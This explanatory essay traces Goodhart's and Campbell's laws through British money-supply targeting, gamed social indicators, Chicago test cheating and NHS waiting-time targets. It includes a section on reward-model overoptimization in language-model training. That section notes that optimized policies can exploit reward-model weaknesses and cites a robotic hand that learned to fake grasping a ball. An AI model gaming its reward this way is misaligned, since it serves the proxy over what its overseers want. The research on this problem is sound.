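# Goodhart's and Campbell's Laws, from Monetary Policy to AI Alignment

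## Goals, proxies and optimization

According to Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, a number that people use to judge how well something is going tends to become a worse guide once they try to control or reward it. Goodhart's law comes from monetary economics and Campbell's from the study of social programmes. AI researchers later took up the idea because they train systems to raise numerical scores that are rarely the thing they want.

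Waiting time is a fair proxy for how well a hospital emergency department is doing because, as *Notes on Targeting* (2023) points out, the longer patients wait, the more likely their wellbeing is to suffer. A government then sets hospitals a waiting-time target, measured from when a patient passes a certain point, and hospitals respond by holding patients in ambulances outside that point. The patients wait just as long, but their time in the ambulance isn't recorded.

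The target can still be useful. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on New Zealand's target for emergency departments, distinguishes the measure (how long patients spend in the department) from the target (an externally imposed limit on that time). It notes that the studies which found perverse effects also found genuine improvements. How much less informative a measure becomes under pressure, and whether the pressure does more good than harm in the meantime, have to be judged case by case.

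Three short statements of the idea are in circulation. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, wrote in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more subject it will be to "corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, an article on EU law and recommender systems, presents Strathern's sentence as a summary of Goodhart's, but all three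 statements make different claims.

### Goal, proxy and pressure

The true goal is what the person or institution using a measure wants, whether or not anyone can observe it. A proxy is a measurable quantity they use in its place. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write G(s) for the value of any possible state s of a system under the true goal, and M(s) for its value under the proxy. The person in charge does not know enough to act on G(s), so they act on M(s).

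Some gap between a goal and its proxy is almost unavoidable. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* traces this gap to limits of time, information and resources. For example, journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but that information does not exist yet, and examiners can set only a limited number of questions.

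A proxy can be usable even though it differs from the goal, because the two correlate. Two quantities correlate over a set of cases if high values of one tend to come with high values of the other, and a correlation over one set may not hold over another. Suppose short recorded waits went with good care in last year's hospital data. Most of those hospitals had no reason to keep ambulances waiting outside to shorten their recorded waits, so the correlation need not hold for hospitals that now have one.

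Optimization pressure is how strongly people select or train for a high value of the proxy. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the person in charge picks a cutoff c and accepts only states where the proxy M(s) is at least c. Accepting only the top one in a thousand states applies much stronger pressure than accepting the top half. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse.

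Under that definition, the goal may still improve, but by less than one would expect from the proxy. It may also level off or get worse, possibly ending below where it was before optimization began. People who invoke Goodhart's law often mean that the goal gets worse, but a weakened correlation isn't enough to establish that.

### Selecting, intervening and rewarding

How optimization pressure reaches the system also matters. A company that wants to put up windmills, for example, can rank existing sites by measured wind speed and keep the best ones. This is selection, because it changes which sites the company ends up with but not the sites themselves.

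Building windmills is an intervention that changes the system. Many windmills in one area can alter the wind there enough to invalidate the relationship the company relied on when it chose the area. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this can happen even to someone who understood the original relationship perfectly, because the action itself broke it.

A person rewarded for raising a proxy can find out how it is computed. Gresham College's *The Perverse and the Reverse* describes a financial services organisation that gave its helpline staff a target for minutes per customer query and tied bonuses to it. The staff soon found that they could hit the target fairly accurately. Manheim and Garrabrant model such an incentive by adding the employer's proxy to the worker's existing goal. The sum includes the employer's true goal only to the extent that the worker already cared about it. In what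 follows, gaming means using knowledge of how a proxy is computed to raise it in ways that do not serve the true goal.

These distinctions feed into the four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant name: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Training a language model on human preferences

Much of the recent evidence on Goodhart's law comes from language models. A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by rewarding what they do, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions or text. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to a given prompt.

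*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further on good answers that people have written. Good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or safety there is often no single correct one. People find it much easier to choose between two answers, so developers next collect these comparisons.

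Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset, in which a user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. The comparison records that preference but not the reason for it, which could have been the name, the caution or even the length.

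Developers then use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score r. Training fits the scores so that

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two scores are equal, the predicted preference is 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction, and a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers.

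In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The policy it starts from is the reference policy. Reward models have weaknesses, and a policy that moves far from its starting point may come to exploit them instead of giving better answers. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason why developers usually subtract a penalty for distance, so that training maximizes

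average score − β × (KL divergence from the reference policy),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is a measure of distance between policies, which the next part defines. This problem has an exact solution, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, recall. The ideal policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, an answer that scores two points above another gains on it by a factor of about 7. With β = 0.5 the factor is about 55. Lowering β is therefore one way to raise the optimization pressure.

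Some newer methods skip parts of this process but still rely on a proxy. Direct preference optimization fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, and other methods set the reward by using a program to check the answer.

The standard procedure uses two proxies. The reward model stands in for the choices of the people who compared the answers, and those choices stand in for what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) distinguish errors in the first proxy from errors in the second, but their experiments measure only the first kind. As an example of the second kind, they cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Even a reward model that predicted the human judgments perfectly would have rewarded this behavior.

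### KL divergence and best-of-n sampling

To plot what happens as optimization pressure rises, researchers need a number for the horizontal axis. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the optimized policy π from the reference policy π_ref:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

To calculate the divergence, one draws many answers from the new policy, takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is than under the reference policy, and averages the results. If the two policies are the same, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. If the new policy gives only answers from the top-scoring tenth of the reference policy's answers, in their original proportions, each is ten times likelier than before and the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural,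 and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.

The simplest way to put pressure on a reward model involves no further training of the policy at all. In best-of-n sampling, one draws n answers to the same prompt from the reference policy, scores them all with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. This is pure selection. Its divergence from the reference policy has a well-known formula:

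KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation ranks all the answers the reference policy could give by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, so that a single draw's rank u is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n draws falls below rank u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. The best draw is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single draw to land near rank u. The logarithm of that ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best draw, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the ratio averages log n − (n − 1)/n, which is the formula.

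| n | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

The divergence grows very slowly as the number of samples increases. A thousand samples per prompt give about 5.9 nats, and 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues drew, give about 10. Reaching 20 nats this way would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt.

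The early samples look even more valuable when measured by win rate. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-n answer beats a single fresh answer, as judged by the same reward model, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is already 91% at n = 10, and the next 990 samples raise it by only about 9 percentage points.

Beirami and colleagues also found that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy that initially outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n outputs 1 almost every time, and the true divergence rises toward a limit of log 2, about 0.69 nats. At n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9. The derivation above fails here because it assumes that the n samples are all different.

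The formula is close when repeated answers are unlikely. By Beirami and colleagues' bound, if no single answer has a probability above one in 20 million, the error at n = 1,000 is at most a tenth of a nat. Long free-form answers probably meet that condition most of the time, because they can be worded in so many ways. Answers to yes-or-no questions don't meet it, and neither would those of a model that often returned the same stock refusal.

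Even when computed exactly, KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of optimization pressure. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without raising any score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot and add little divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a comparable effect. Best-of-n stays near the reference policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts where the previous one ended, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They conclude that KL works well for tracking a single method as the pressure rises, but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

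## How Britain's money supply measure failed

### Why central bankers wanted a stable demand for money

Charles Goodhart moved from the London School of Economics to the Bank of England, Britain's central bank, in 1968. Britain had devalued the pound the year before and was borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which limited domestic credit as a condition of its loans. *Whither Now?*, a memoir (Goodhart, 1997), describes how the IMF calculated those limits. Officials first agreed on a plan for output and prices, which together give the country's income in money terms. They put that income and expected interest rates into an equation for the demand for money, the amount of money that people and firms want to hold. The equation gave the quantity of money that fitted the plan. Officials then allowed for money arriving from abroad to get a ceiling on new domestic credit.

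If spending ran ahead of the plan, people would want more money, credit would reach its ceiling and the government would have to tighten policy. The government's goal was steady growth in incomes with low inflation, and it used the quantity of money as a proxy for whether the country was on course. The proxy was good only if the equation was stable. If firms decided for some unrelated reason to hold a fifth more money at the same income and interest rates, the money figures would look like those of a boom even though incomes hadn't risen.

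Many British economists doubted that the equation was stable. The Radcliffe Report, published in 1959 after an official inquiry, had denied that the ratio of income to money was stable or even a useful concept. The Bank therefore asked Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett to estimate the equation using British data. In 1970 they reported a fairly stable relationship for both main definitions of money.

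Narrow money, or M1, was roughly cash plus current accounts. It left out time deposits, which earn interest but which customers can withdraw only after notice or a fixed term. Broad money, or M3, also included time deposits, among them the very large sums that companies place with banks. (Officials later used sterling M3, which leaves out deposits in foreign currencies.) The Bank of England preferred M3 because its staff could trace its growth through the banks' accounts to government borrowing, bank lending and flows from abroad. The Bank's *Setting monetary objectives* gives a similar reason, that broad money fitted into the same framework as the other fiscal and monetary figures.

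### The 1971 reform and Hacche's test

Since 1939 the authorities had controlled bank lending more or less continuously by direct order. Officials at the Bank thought these controls were inefficient and increasingly easy to get around, and Goodhart's equation gave them an argument for dropping the controls. If a rise in interest rates reliably reduced the amount of money people wanted to hold, the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone. The Treasury worried about a credit explosion but eventually agreed.

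The reform, called Competition and Credit Control, took effect in September 1971. It abolished the ceilings on lending and ended a cartel in which the clearing banks (the big high-street banks) all paid depositors two percentage points less than Bank rate, the Bank of England's official interest rate.

In 1974, Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England research paper, checked whether the old relationship had survived. The paper assumes that the amount of money people want, M*, follows

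log M* = a₀ + a₁ log Y + a₂ log P + a₃ log(1 + r),

where Y is real spending, P the price level and r the interest rate on other assets. Hacche set a₂ to 1, so that if all prices double, people want twice as much money. People adjust gradually, closing a fixed share of the gap between the money they have and the money they want each quarter. For M3 the estimated share was 36%, which means that they close about 83% of the gap within a year.

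Hacche fitted the equations to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, then used them to predict the quantity of money in each of the next ten quarters. The test was fairly lenient, because each prediction started from the actual quantity in the previous quarter, which kept errors from building up.

M3 grew faster than the equation predicted in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them the error was more than two standard errors. The standard error, just under 1% for M3, is the typical size of the equation's errors in the period it was fitted to. If the equation had still held, errors that large would have occurred in about one quarter in twenty.

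For M1, only two errors out of ten were that large. The M1 equation was less precise, with a standard error of 1.35%, so it could miss by more before an error counted as large. But the growth figures show the same contrast. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%, while companies' holdings of M3 roughly doubled.

Hacche argued that the reform had made M3 more attractive to hold. The clearing banks had begun to bid at market rates for large ("wholesale") deposits and to issue certificates of deposit, which are receipts for such deposits that the holder can sell. A company that would once have lent its spare cash to a local authority could now get a competitive rate from its bank. When it moved the cash, M3 rose, even if the company's spending stayed the same. M1 included none of these deposits, which would explain why its equation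 held up better. Canada had passed a similar reform in 1967, and its money figures followed much the same pattern over the next two years.

To test the explanation, Hacche refitted the equations on data up to the end of 1972. Without a deposit rate, the M3 equation implied that people moved away from the amount of money they wanted. Adding the rate on certificates of deposit removed this implausible result, and only one of the next five predictions missed by more than two standard errors. This supports the explanation only weakly, because Hacche had picked that version of the rate from four candidates and the data covered only five quarters of the new system. The estimated long-run effect of spending on M3 also roughly doubled, so the deposit rate can't have been the only thing that changed.

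The economists Michael Artis and Mervyn Lewis had suggested instead that the equation was still right but banks had created more money than people wanted to hold. Hacche asked why, if so, M1 showed no sign of an excess, and why companies with too much money were so keen to borrow more.

### Round-tripping

Some of the growth in M3 came from companies that borrowed from banks just to lend the money straight back. This was possible because a large, safe company could usually borrow on overdraft at one percentage point above its bank's base rate, which the bank adjusted slowly, while rates on wholesale deposits changed with the market.

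Suppose the base rate is 10%, a company can borrow on its overdraft at 11%, and three-month wholesale deposits pay 12%. If the company borrows £1 million and deposits it, it makes a profit of £2,500 over the three months for almost no work or risk. Bank lending and M3 both rise by £1 million, but the company has not bought anything with the money.

Nobody knows how much of M3's growth came from round-tripping. Hacche tried to estimate it but rejected the result as implausibly large. He thought round-tripping had caused sharp movements from quarter to quarter but probably had little effect on M3's growth over the longer run.

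The companies wanted the interest margin and were not gaming M3, which they had no reason to care about. The Bank of England's 1982 review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, points out that when short-term interest rates rose, wholesale rates usually rose before base rates. A rate rise meant to slow M3 could therefore make the problem worse for a while by making round-tripping more profitable.

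Pressure on the banks' reserves had a similar side effect. In December 1972 the Bank required banks to place 1% of their main sterling deposits with it, and by December 1973 it had raised this to 5%. Banks also had to hold a minimum share in certain safe assets, and placing money with the Bank left them closer to that minimum. They tended to respond by bidding harder for new deposits and using the money to buy more of the safe assets, rather than by lending less, and this added to M3. M3 grew by 28% over 1973 as a whole.

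### The corset

In late 1973, Edward Heath's government told the Bank to slow money growth without raising interest rates further, which left direct controls. Goodhart set out the options in a note. The Bank could limit loans or deposits, and it could limit their level or their growth. He and John Fforde, the director responsible for domestic monetary policy, preferred a limit on the growth of interest-bearing deposits, because banks had been competing too hard for these deposits and could discourage them by offering a lower rate.

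The Bank of England announced the scheme, soon nicknamed the corset, in December 1973. A bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew by more than 8% in the first six months had to place part of the excess with the Bank of England at no interest. This share rose from 5% for a small excess to 50% for a large one. At the top rate, a bank that took in another £100 of these deposits could lend only £50 of it. If it paid depositors 13%, it owed £13 a year in interest on the £100, which was 26% of the £50 it could lend.

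Goodhart recalls that the corset worked rather well at first. M3 growth slowed sharply, but the economy was also turning down and companies wanted less credit, so the corset may have caused only part of the slowdown. The Bank used it again from November 1976 to August 1977 and from June 1978 to June 1980. By then the banks had learned to take in extra deposits when they expected the corset to return, so that their permitted growth would start from a higher level. The authorities responded by backdating the starting level.

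Banks also helped their customers to borrow from each other without making a loan themselves. The main method worked as follows:

- A company that wanted to borrow £1 million wrote a bill, a promise to pay that sum in, say, three months.
- Its bank guaranteed the bill.
- Another company with spare cash bought the bill instead of making a deposit.

The borrower got its money, and the lender got something about as safe and easy to sell as a certificate of deposit. But the bank had only guaranteed the bill, without making a loan or taking a deposit, so nothing appeared in M3. Holdings of these bills outside the banks grew from £150 million in early 1978 to nearly £2,700 million in the second quarter of 1980.

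Analysts could estimate the amount of bills fairly accurately from published figures, and many used an "adjusted" sterling M3 that included them. The Bank could have extended the corset to bills, but it argued that companies would then have found ways to lend to each other that were harder to measure. When the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, British companies gained another way around the corset, because they could now borrow from and deposit with banks abroad.

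The Bank removed the corset in June 1980, and the business came back. This was awkward for Margaret Thatcher's government, which had just made sterling M3 the centre of its economic strategy, with a target of 7–11% growth for the year. Goodhart and his colleagues had forecast that sterling M3 would rise by a little over 2% in the first month, but it rose by nearly 5%.

That November Nigel Lawson, then a Treasury minister, told the House of Commons that sterling M3 had grown by 8% in July and August. He said that returning business may have accounted for 4 to 6 points of this, but that nobody could measure it precisely (Hansard, 1980). Lawson had a reason to prefer a high estimate, since the government was missing its target. In July alone, private deposits rose by £3,000 million while bills outside the banks fell by £1,000 million, so bills can explain only about a third of that month's increase.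 The Bank later found little evidence that much of the rest had come back from abroad.

The government's Budget statement the following March went further, saying that the corset had achieved nothing except to make the published figures artificially low, and that its removal had then made them artificially high (Hansard, 1981). The Bank's 1982 review concluded that the corset did restrain wholesale deposits and round-tripping, but that a control kept in place for long would almost inevitably push business elsewhere.

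### Goodhart's remark and the Lucas critique

Goodhart made his remark in 1975, after the M3 equation had failed but before most of the trouble with the corset. The Reserve Bank of Australia had invited him to a conference in Sydney, where he gave a paper on Britain's experience since the 1971 reform. He had noticed that demand-for-money equations had failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. The worst failure was almost always in the equation for the definition of money that the country's central bank preferred. He said this accorded with "Goodhart's Law", that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when it is put under pressure for control purposes.

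The regularity Goodhart had in mind was the equation linking money to income and interest rates, whereas Strathern's later version of the law is about the measure itself. M3 could remain an accurate count of bank deposits while becoming a poor guide to spending.

Goodhart has played down the remark. His memoir calls it a "jocular footnote", and *Goodhart's law*, his entry for the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking*, calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on "some limited empirical observation". In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said he was better known for the remark than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. The memoir also words the law more strongly than the 1975 version. It drops "tend to" and says that a regularity "will collapse" whenever a government tries to rely on it for control.

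The American economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976, known as the Lucas critique. An equation fitted to past data describes what people did under the policies of the time. Because people take policy into account in their decisions, a new policy can change what they do and therefore the equation.

A simplified version of the British case shows how this works. Suppose companies' deposits depend on the gap between the interest rate that banks pay, d, and the rate on other assets, r:

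deposits = A + c × (d − r).

Suppose also that a cartel keeps d fixed. Every one-point rise in r then reduces deposits by c, and an economist looking at the data will conclude that higher interest rates reliably shrink the money supply. Now the cartel ends, and banks raise d by one point whenever r rises by one point. The gap stays the same, so higher interest rates no longer reduce deposits, even though the companies are still following the same rule with the same c.

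The remedy Lucas's argument suggests is to model the decisions behind the data and work out how a new policy would change them. Hacche took a small step in that direction by adding the deposit rate.

In his encyclopedia entry, Goodhart grants that the Lucas critique rests on deeper analysis, and he thinks his law captures its core. But he considers his law somewhat more general because it also covers the officials who set the target. They want to be seen to meet it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others. The Lucas critique is broader in another way, since it applies to any change in policy, with or without a target.

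### Did targeting break the relationship?

Hacche's equation was already failing in the last quarter of 1971, but the government first published a money supply target in 1976. These dates don't fit well with the usual account, in which Britain targeted M3 and the relationship then broke down. Goodhart's encyclopedia entry describes the failed measures as targets, while his memoir calls them the central banks' preferred indicators, which is closer to the British record.

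The Bank did, however, follow unpublished money supply objectives from 1971, as Needham shows in *Britain's money supply experiment, 1971-73*. According to a *Chronology of events* for the period, the Chancellor, Anthony Barber, agreed to an unpublished 20% target for M3 at the time of his "dash for growth" Budget in 1972. It is less clear how seriously anyone took these targets. *The long road to 1981*, a history of British money supply targets, quotes a Treasury official's view that if a target had to be something "aimed at and hit", Britain could not have one.

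Banks and companies could not have gamed a secret target, which could have affected them only through what officials did to meet it. But the Bank's squeeze on reserves began in December 1972, when the M3 equation's predictions had already been badly wrong for about a year. Deregulation explains the timing much better, as well as why M1 was largely unaffected. Official pressure probably worsened the problem in 1973, but it is unlikely to have started it.

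Goodhart's law may still apply less directly. The Bank had cited the equation's stability as a reason to remove the controls under which it had been stable. The Bank was therefore relying on a regularity for control purposes, even if nobody was yet trying hard to control M3. This is also close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart, where an intervention breaks the relationship that justified it.

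Luck may also explain the international pattern that prompted Goodhart's remark. He notes in his encyclopedia entry that each country tended to choose the definition of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with income. If several definitions are about equally good, the one with the best record has probably been lucky, and it will tend to do worse afterwards even if nobody tries to control it. Data from a few countries over a few years, all affected by an oil shock and rising inflation, are not enough to distinguish this effect from the one Goodhart proposed.

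M3 still had some use. Its growth surged in 1972–73 and then fell back, and inflation later did the same. Goodhart recalls that this convinced nearly all British monetarists, who held that money growth drives inflation, that broad money was the right measure to watch. According to Needham, the Bank concluded from the same years that tight control of the money supply was impracticable, while Conservative policymakers concluded the opposite.

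The corset is a better example of the law than the failure of 1971–73. It put direct pressure on a large part of M3, and banks and companies responded by moving business where the figures did not count it. In the early 1980s, sterling M3 kept growing fast while inflation fell, so the link between money and prices failed again, this time under a published target. But the government had just removed the corset and exchange controls, and Nick Macpherson, a former head of the Treasury, blames the removal of such restrictions for distorting that link. Because targeting and deregulation happened together, we can't tell from the British figures alone how much each contributed.

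## Campbell's law and the corruption of social indicators

### Reforms as experiments

Donald Campbell, a social psychologist at Northwestern University, studied how to tell what a policy did when much else changed at the same time, a question that Britain's money figures leave open. His 1969 paper *Reforms as Experiments* argues that governments should try out new programmes, find out whether they work, and keep, change or drop them accordingly. Ideally, a lottery would decide who takes part. Where that is impossible, researchers can compare figures from long periods before and after the reform.

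Campbell illustrated the difficulty with a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. The state had a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955 and 284 in 1956, the first year of the crackdown. The governor announced that the crackdown had saved 40 lives. But he had acted because 1955 was so bad. Traffic deaths vary from year to year by chance, so a more ordinary year usually follows an exceptionally bad one even without a crackdown. Campbell thought the crackdown had done some good, but at least part of the fall would have happened anyway.

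Comparing figures from before and after a reform assumes that they mean the same thing in both periods. A fall in recorded crime is evidence that a new policing policy works only if the police still record crimes in the same way, and Campbell's law explains why they might not.

### A corrupted indicator and a distorted process

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) stated his law as two laws in one sentence. The more people rely on an indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt the figure, and the more its use tends to distort the process it measures. He claimed this "at least" for the United States and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Both laws are matters of degree, and neither implies that a heavily used indicator is worthless or that people would be better off without it.

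Campbell supported his claim that using an indicator for decisions corrupts it partly by comparing Chicago's election results with its census figures. People trusted the census more, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census figures for political decisions.

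Some of his examples involve both a false figure and a distorted process. American police departments came under pressure when their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved, was low. Citing research by Jerome Skolnick, Campbell reports that some officers did not record complaints, or recorded them only after solving the crime. Burglars caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many confessed to burglaries they had not committed, which would have made both the clearance rate and the sentences wrong.

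In other cases the figures were accurate but no longer showed how well an organization was doing its job. A Soviet nail factory with a target for total weight would make only its largest nails, and one with a target for the number of nails would make only its smallest. Managers at an American employment office rated staff on their number of job placements, so the staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place.

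Campbell's school example comes from Texarkana, where a programme paid private contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions that would be on the final test, and defended this by pointing out that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test. Campbell thought tests could be good indicators of achievement when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value once the scores became the goal.

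In Campbell's example from the Vietnam War, early estimates of enemy casualties were unbelievably high, so the US military replaced them with what was meant to be a more accurate measure, a count of bodies left on the battlefield. Officials then used the count to judge individual units, and commanders began to pursue bodies as well as, or instead of, control of territory. Campbell also explains Lieutenant Calley's part in the My Lai massacre this way. This is a strong claim, and he offers no evidence that the count motivated Calley.

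The difference between the two claims matters for fixing the problem, because an auditor could discover the unrecorded complaints but would find nothing wrong with the nail factory's books.

### Cheating on Chicago's school tests

Campbell's anecdotes show that people corrupt indicators, but not how often. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) estimated how often teachers or administrators alter pupils' answer sheets. The study used pupils' answers to every question on Chicago's annual reading and mathematics tests for grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000.

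They looked for two signs. When a teacher changes answers, the class's scores jump that year and tend to fall back the next, because the pupils have not learned anything extra. The answer sheets may also look odd, with the same run of correct answers on many of them, or with pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign can appear by chance, but in honest classrooms the two are almost unrelated, so few honest classrooms should show both. The estimate is therefore

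cheating classrooms = B − N × S × A,

where B is the number of classrooms with both signs, N is the number of all classrooms, and S and A are the shares of honest classrooms with unusual scores and unusual answers. Suppose S and A are both 3%. Out of 10,000 honest classrooms, about 9 would show both signs by chance. If 120 actually do, then about 111 of them probably cheated.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in 4–5% of classrooms a year, or about 200 classrooms. The true share is probably higher. They tested their method by altering some answers. It caught fewer than 4% of the altered classes when they changed three answers for a quarter of the pupils, and about 90% when they changed nine answers for every pupil. The method is also unlikely to catch teachers who gave their pupils extra time.

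A later experiment provides better evidence that the method works. Jacob and Levitt report in *Catching Cheating Teachers* that they used it in spring 2002 to choose classrooms for retesting, and more than 100 took the test again. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept those gains, and so did classes chosen at random.

Campbell's law implies that cheating should become more common as more depends on the scores. In 1996, Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and to hold back pupils in some grades who missed a minimum score. Jacob and Levitt estimate that, in classrooms whose earlier results were one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate of cheating by 0.43 percentage points and the rule on holding pupils back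 raised it by about 0.65 points. These are large increases relative to the base rate of 1.1% on any one test. Classrooms one standard deviation above average showed no significant change, and the average increase across all classrooms was too small to distinguish from chance. Teachers seem to have responded to the risk of missing a cutoff, which most higher-scoring classrooms did not face.

Cheating made the scores misleading for judging some individual classrooms, but it hardly affected the city's average. Jacob and Levitt calculate that even if each cheating teacher had raised every pupil's reading score by two years' progress, the extra cheating after 1996 would have raised the average by only about a hundredth of a year.

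Scores can also rise without cheating or much learning if teachers drill pupils in the kinds of question that a particular test uses. One way to check for this is to see whether pupils also improve on a different test with no rewards or penalties, since drilling should mostly raise scores on the test that counts, while real learning should raise both. Jacob and Levitt describe the evidence from districts with high-stakes tests as mixed, with some improvement in performance but also more teaching to the test and less attention to untested subjects. Chicago's retests do not show whether gains came from drilling or real learning, because drilling would help pupils on a similar test too.

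### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2001 the Department of Health in England began publishing annual star ratings for the trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. It later extended them to ambulance services and other NHS bodies. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, many of them for waiting times. A bad rating was a public embarrassment, and managers could lose their jobs over it. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not use star ratings, which makes them a useful comparison.

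*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes dramatic improvements in England's waiting-time figures. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the second quarter of 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had reportedly waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

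Some of the English figures were false. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. The records showed a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it, whereas accurate records would show a gradual decline. In a separate inquiry, the National Audit Office found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

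The worst harm that Bevan and Hood report came from a target that a hospital had actually met. The hospital shortened waits for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

In the studies Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their targets. The low figure comes from spot checks at 41 trusts, three of which had deliberately misreported their waiting lists. The high figure comes from the ambulance services. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so the true share could lie outside this range. Bevan and Hood concluded that they did not know how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

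The patient surveys they cite offer limited evidence that waits did get shorter. In 2002/03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of their emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients said they had been seen in that time. Two years later the official national figure was 96% and the patients' figure was 77%. Hospitals therefore seem to have overstated their performance, but the patients' figure still rose by eight points. Patients may misjudge their waits, but they had no obvious reason to start remembering shorter ones if nothing had changed.

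### Did the four-hour target help patients?

In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman looked for the harmful side effects predicted from the four-hour target. Using data from all 155 English hospital trusts, they found dramatic reductions in waiting times between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of these effects. The case of the eye patients involved a different target, so this finding does not contradict it.

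In *Effort as Investment*, Friedman and Kelman studied a series of temporary incentives for British hospitals and found that performance improved before and after the rewarded periods as well as during them. They also found little evidence that hospitals had neglected other aspects of care. They argue that hospitals had invested in better ways of working, which continued to help after the incentive ended. Some had suspected that hospitals improved only while being measured, and surveys by the British Medical Association had found that many brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the measurement period. But if hospitals had relied only on temporary staff, performance should have fallen again afterwards.

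Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found both distortion and a large benefit in records of visits to English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then, a hospital that missed the target for the week could be fined about $300 for each late patient, more than twice its average payment for treating one.

Every public hospital with an emergency department had the same target, and there were no systematic data from before its introduction, so Gruber and colleagues could not compare hospitals with and without it. Instead, they used the spike in visits that ended just before the four-hour mark. They estimated the smooth distribution of waiting times they would expect without the spike, and took the difference as the effect of the target.

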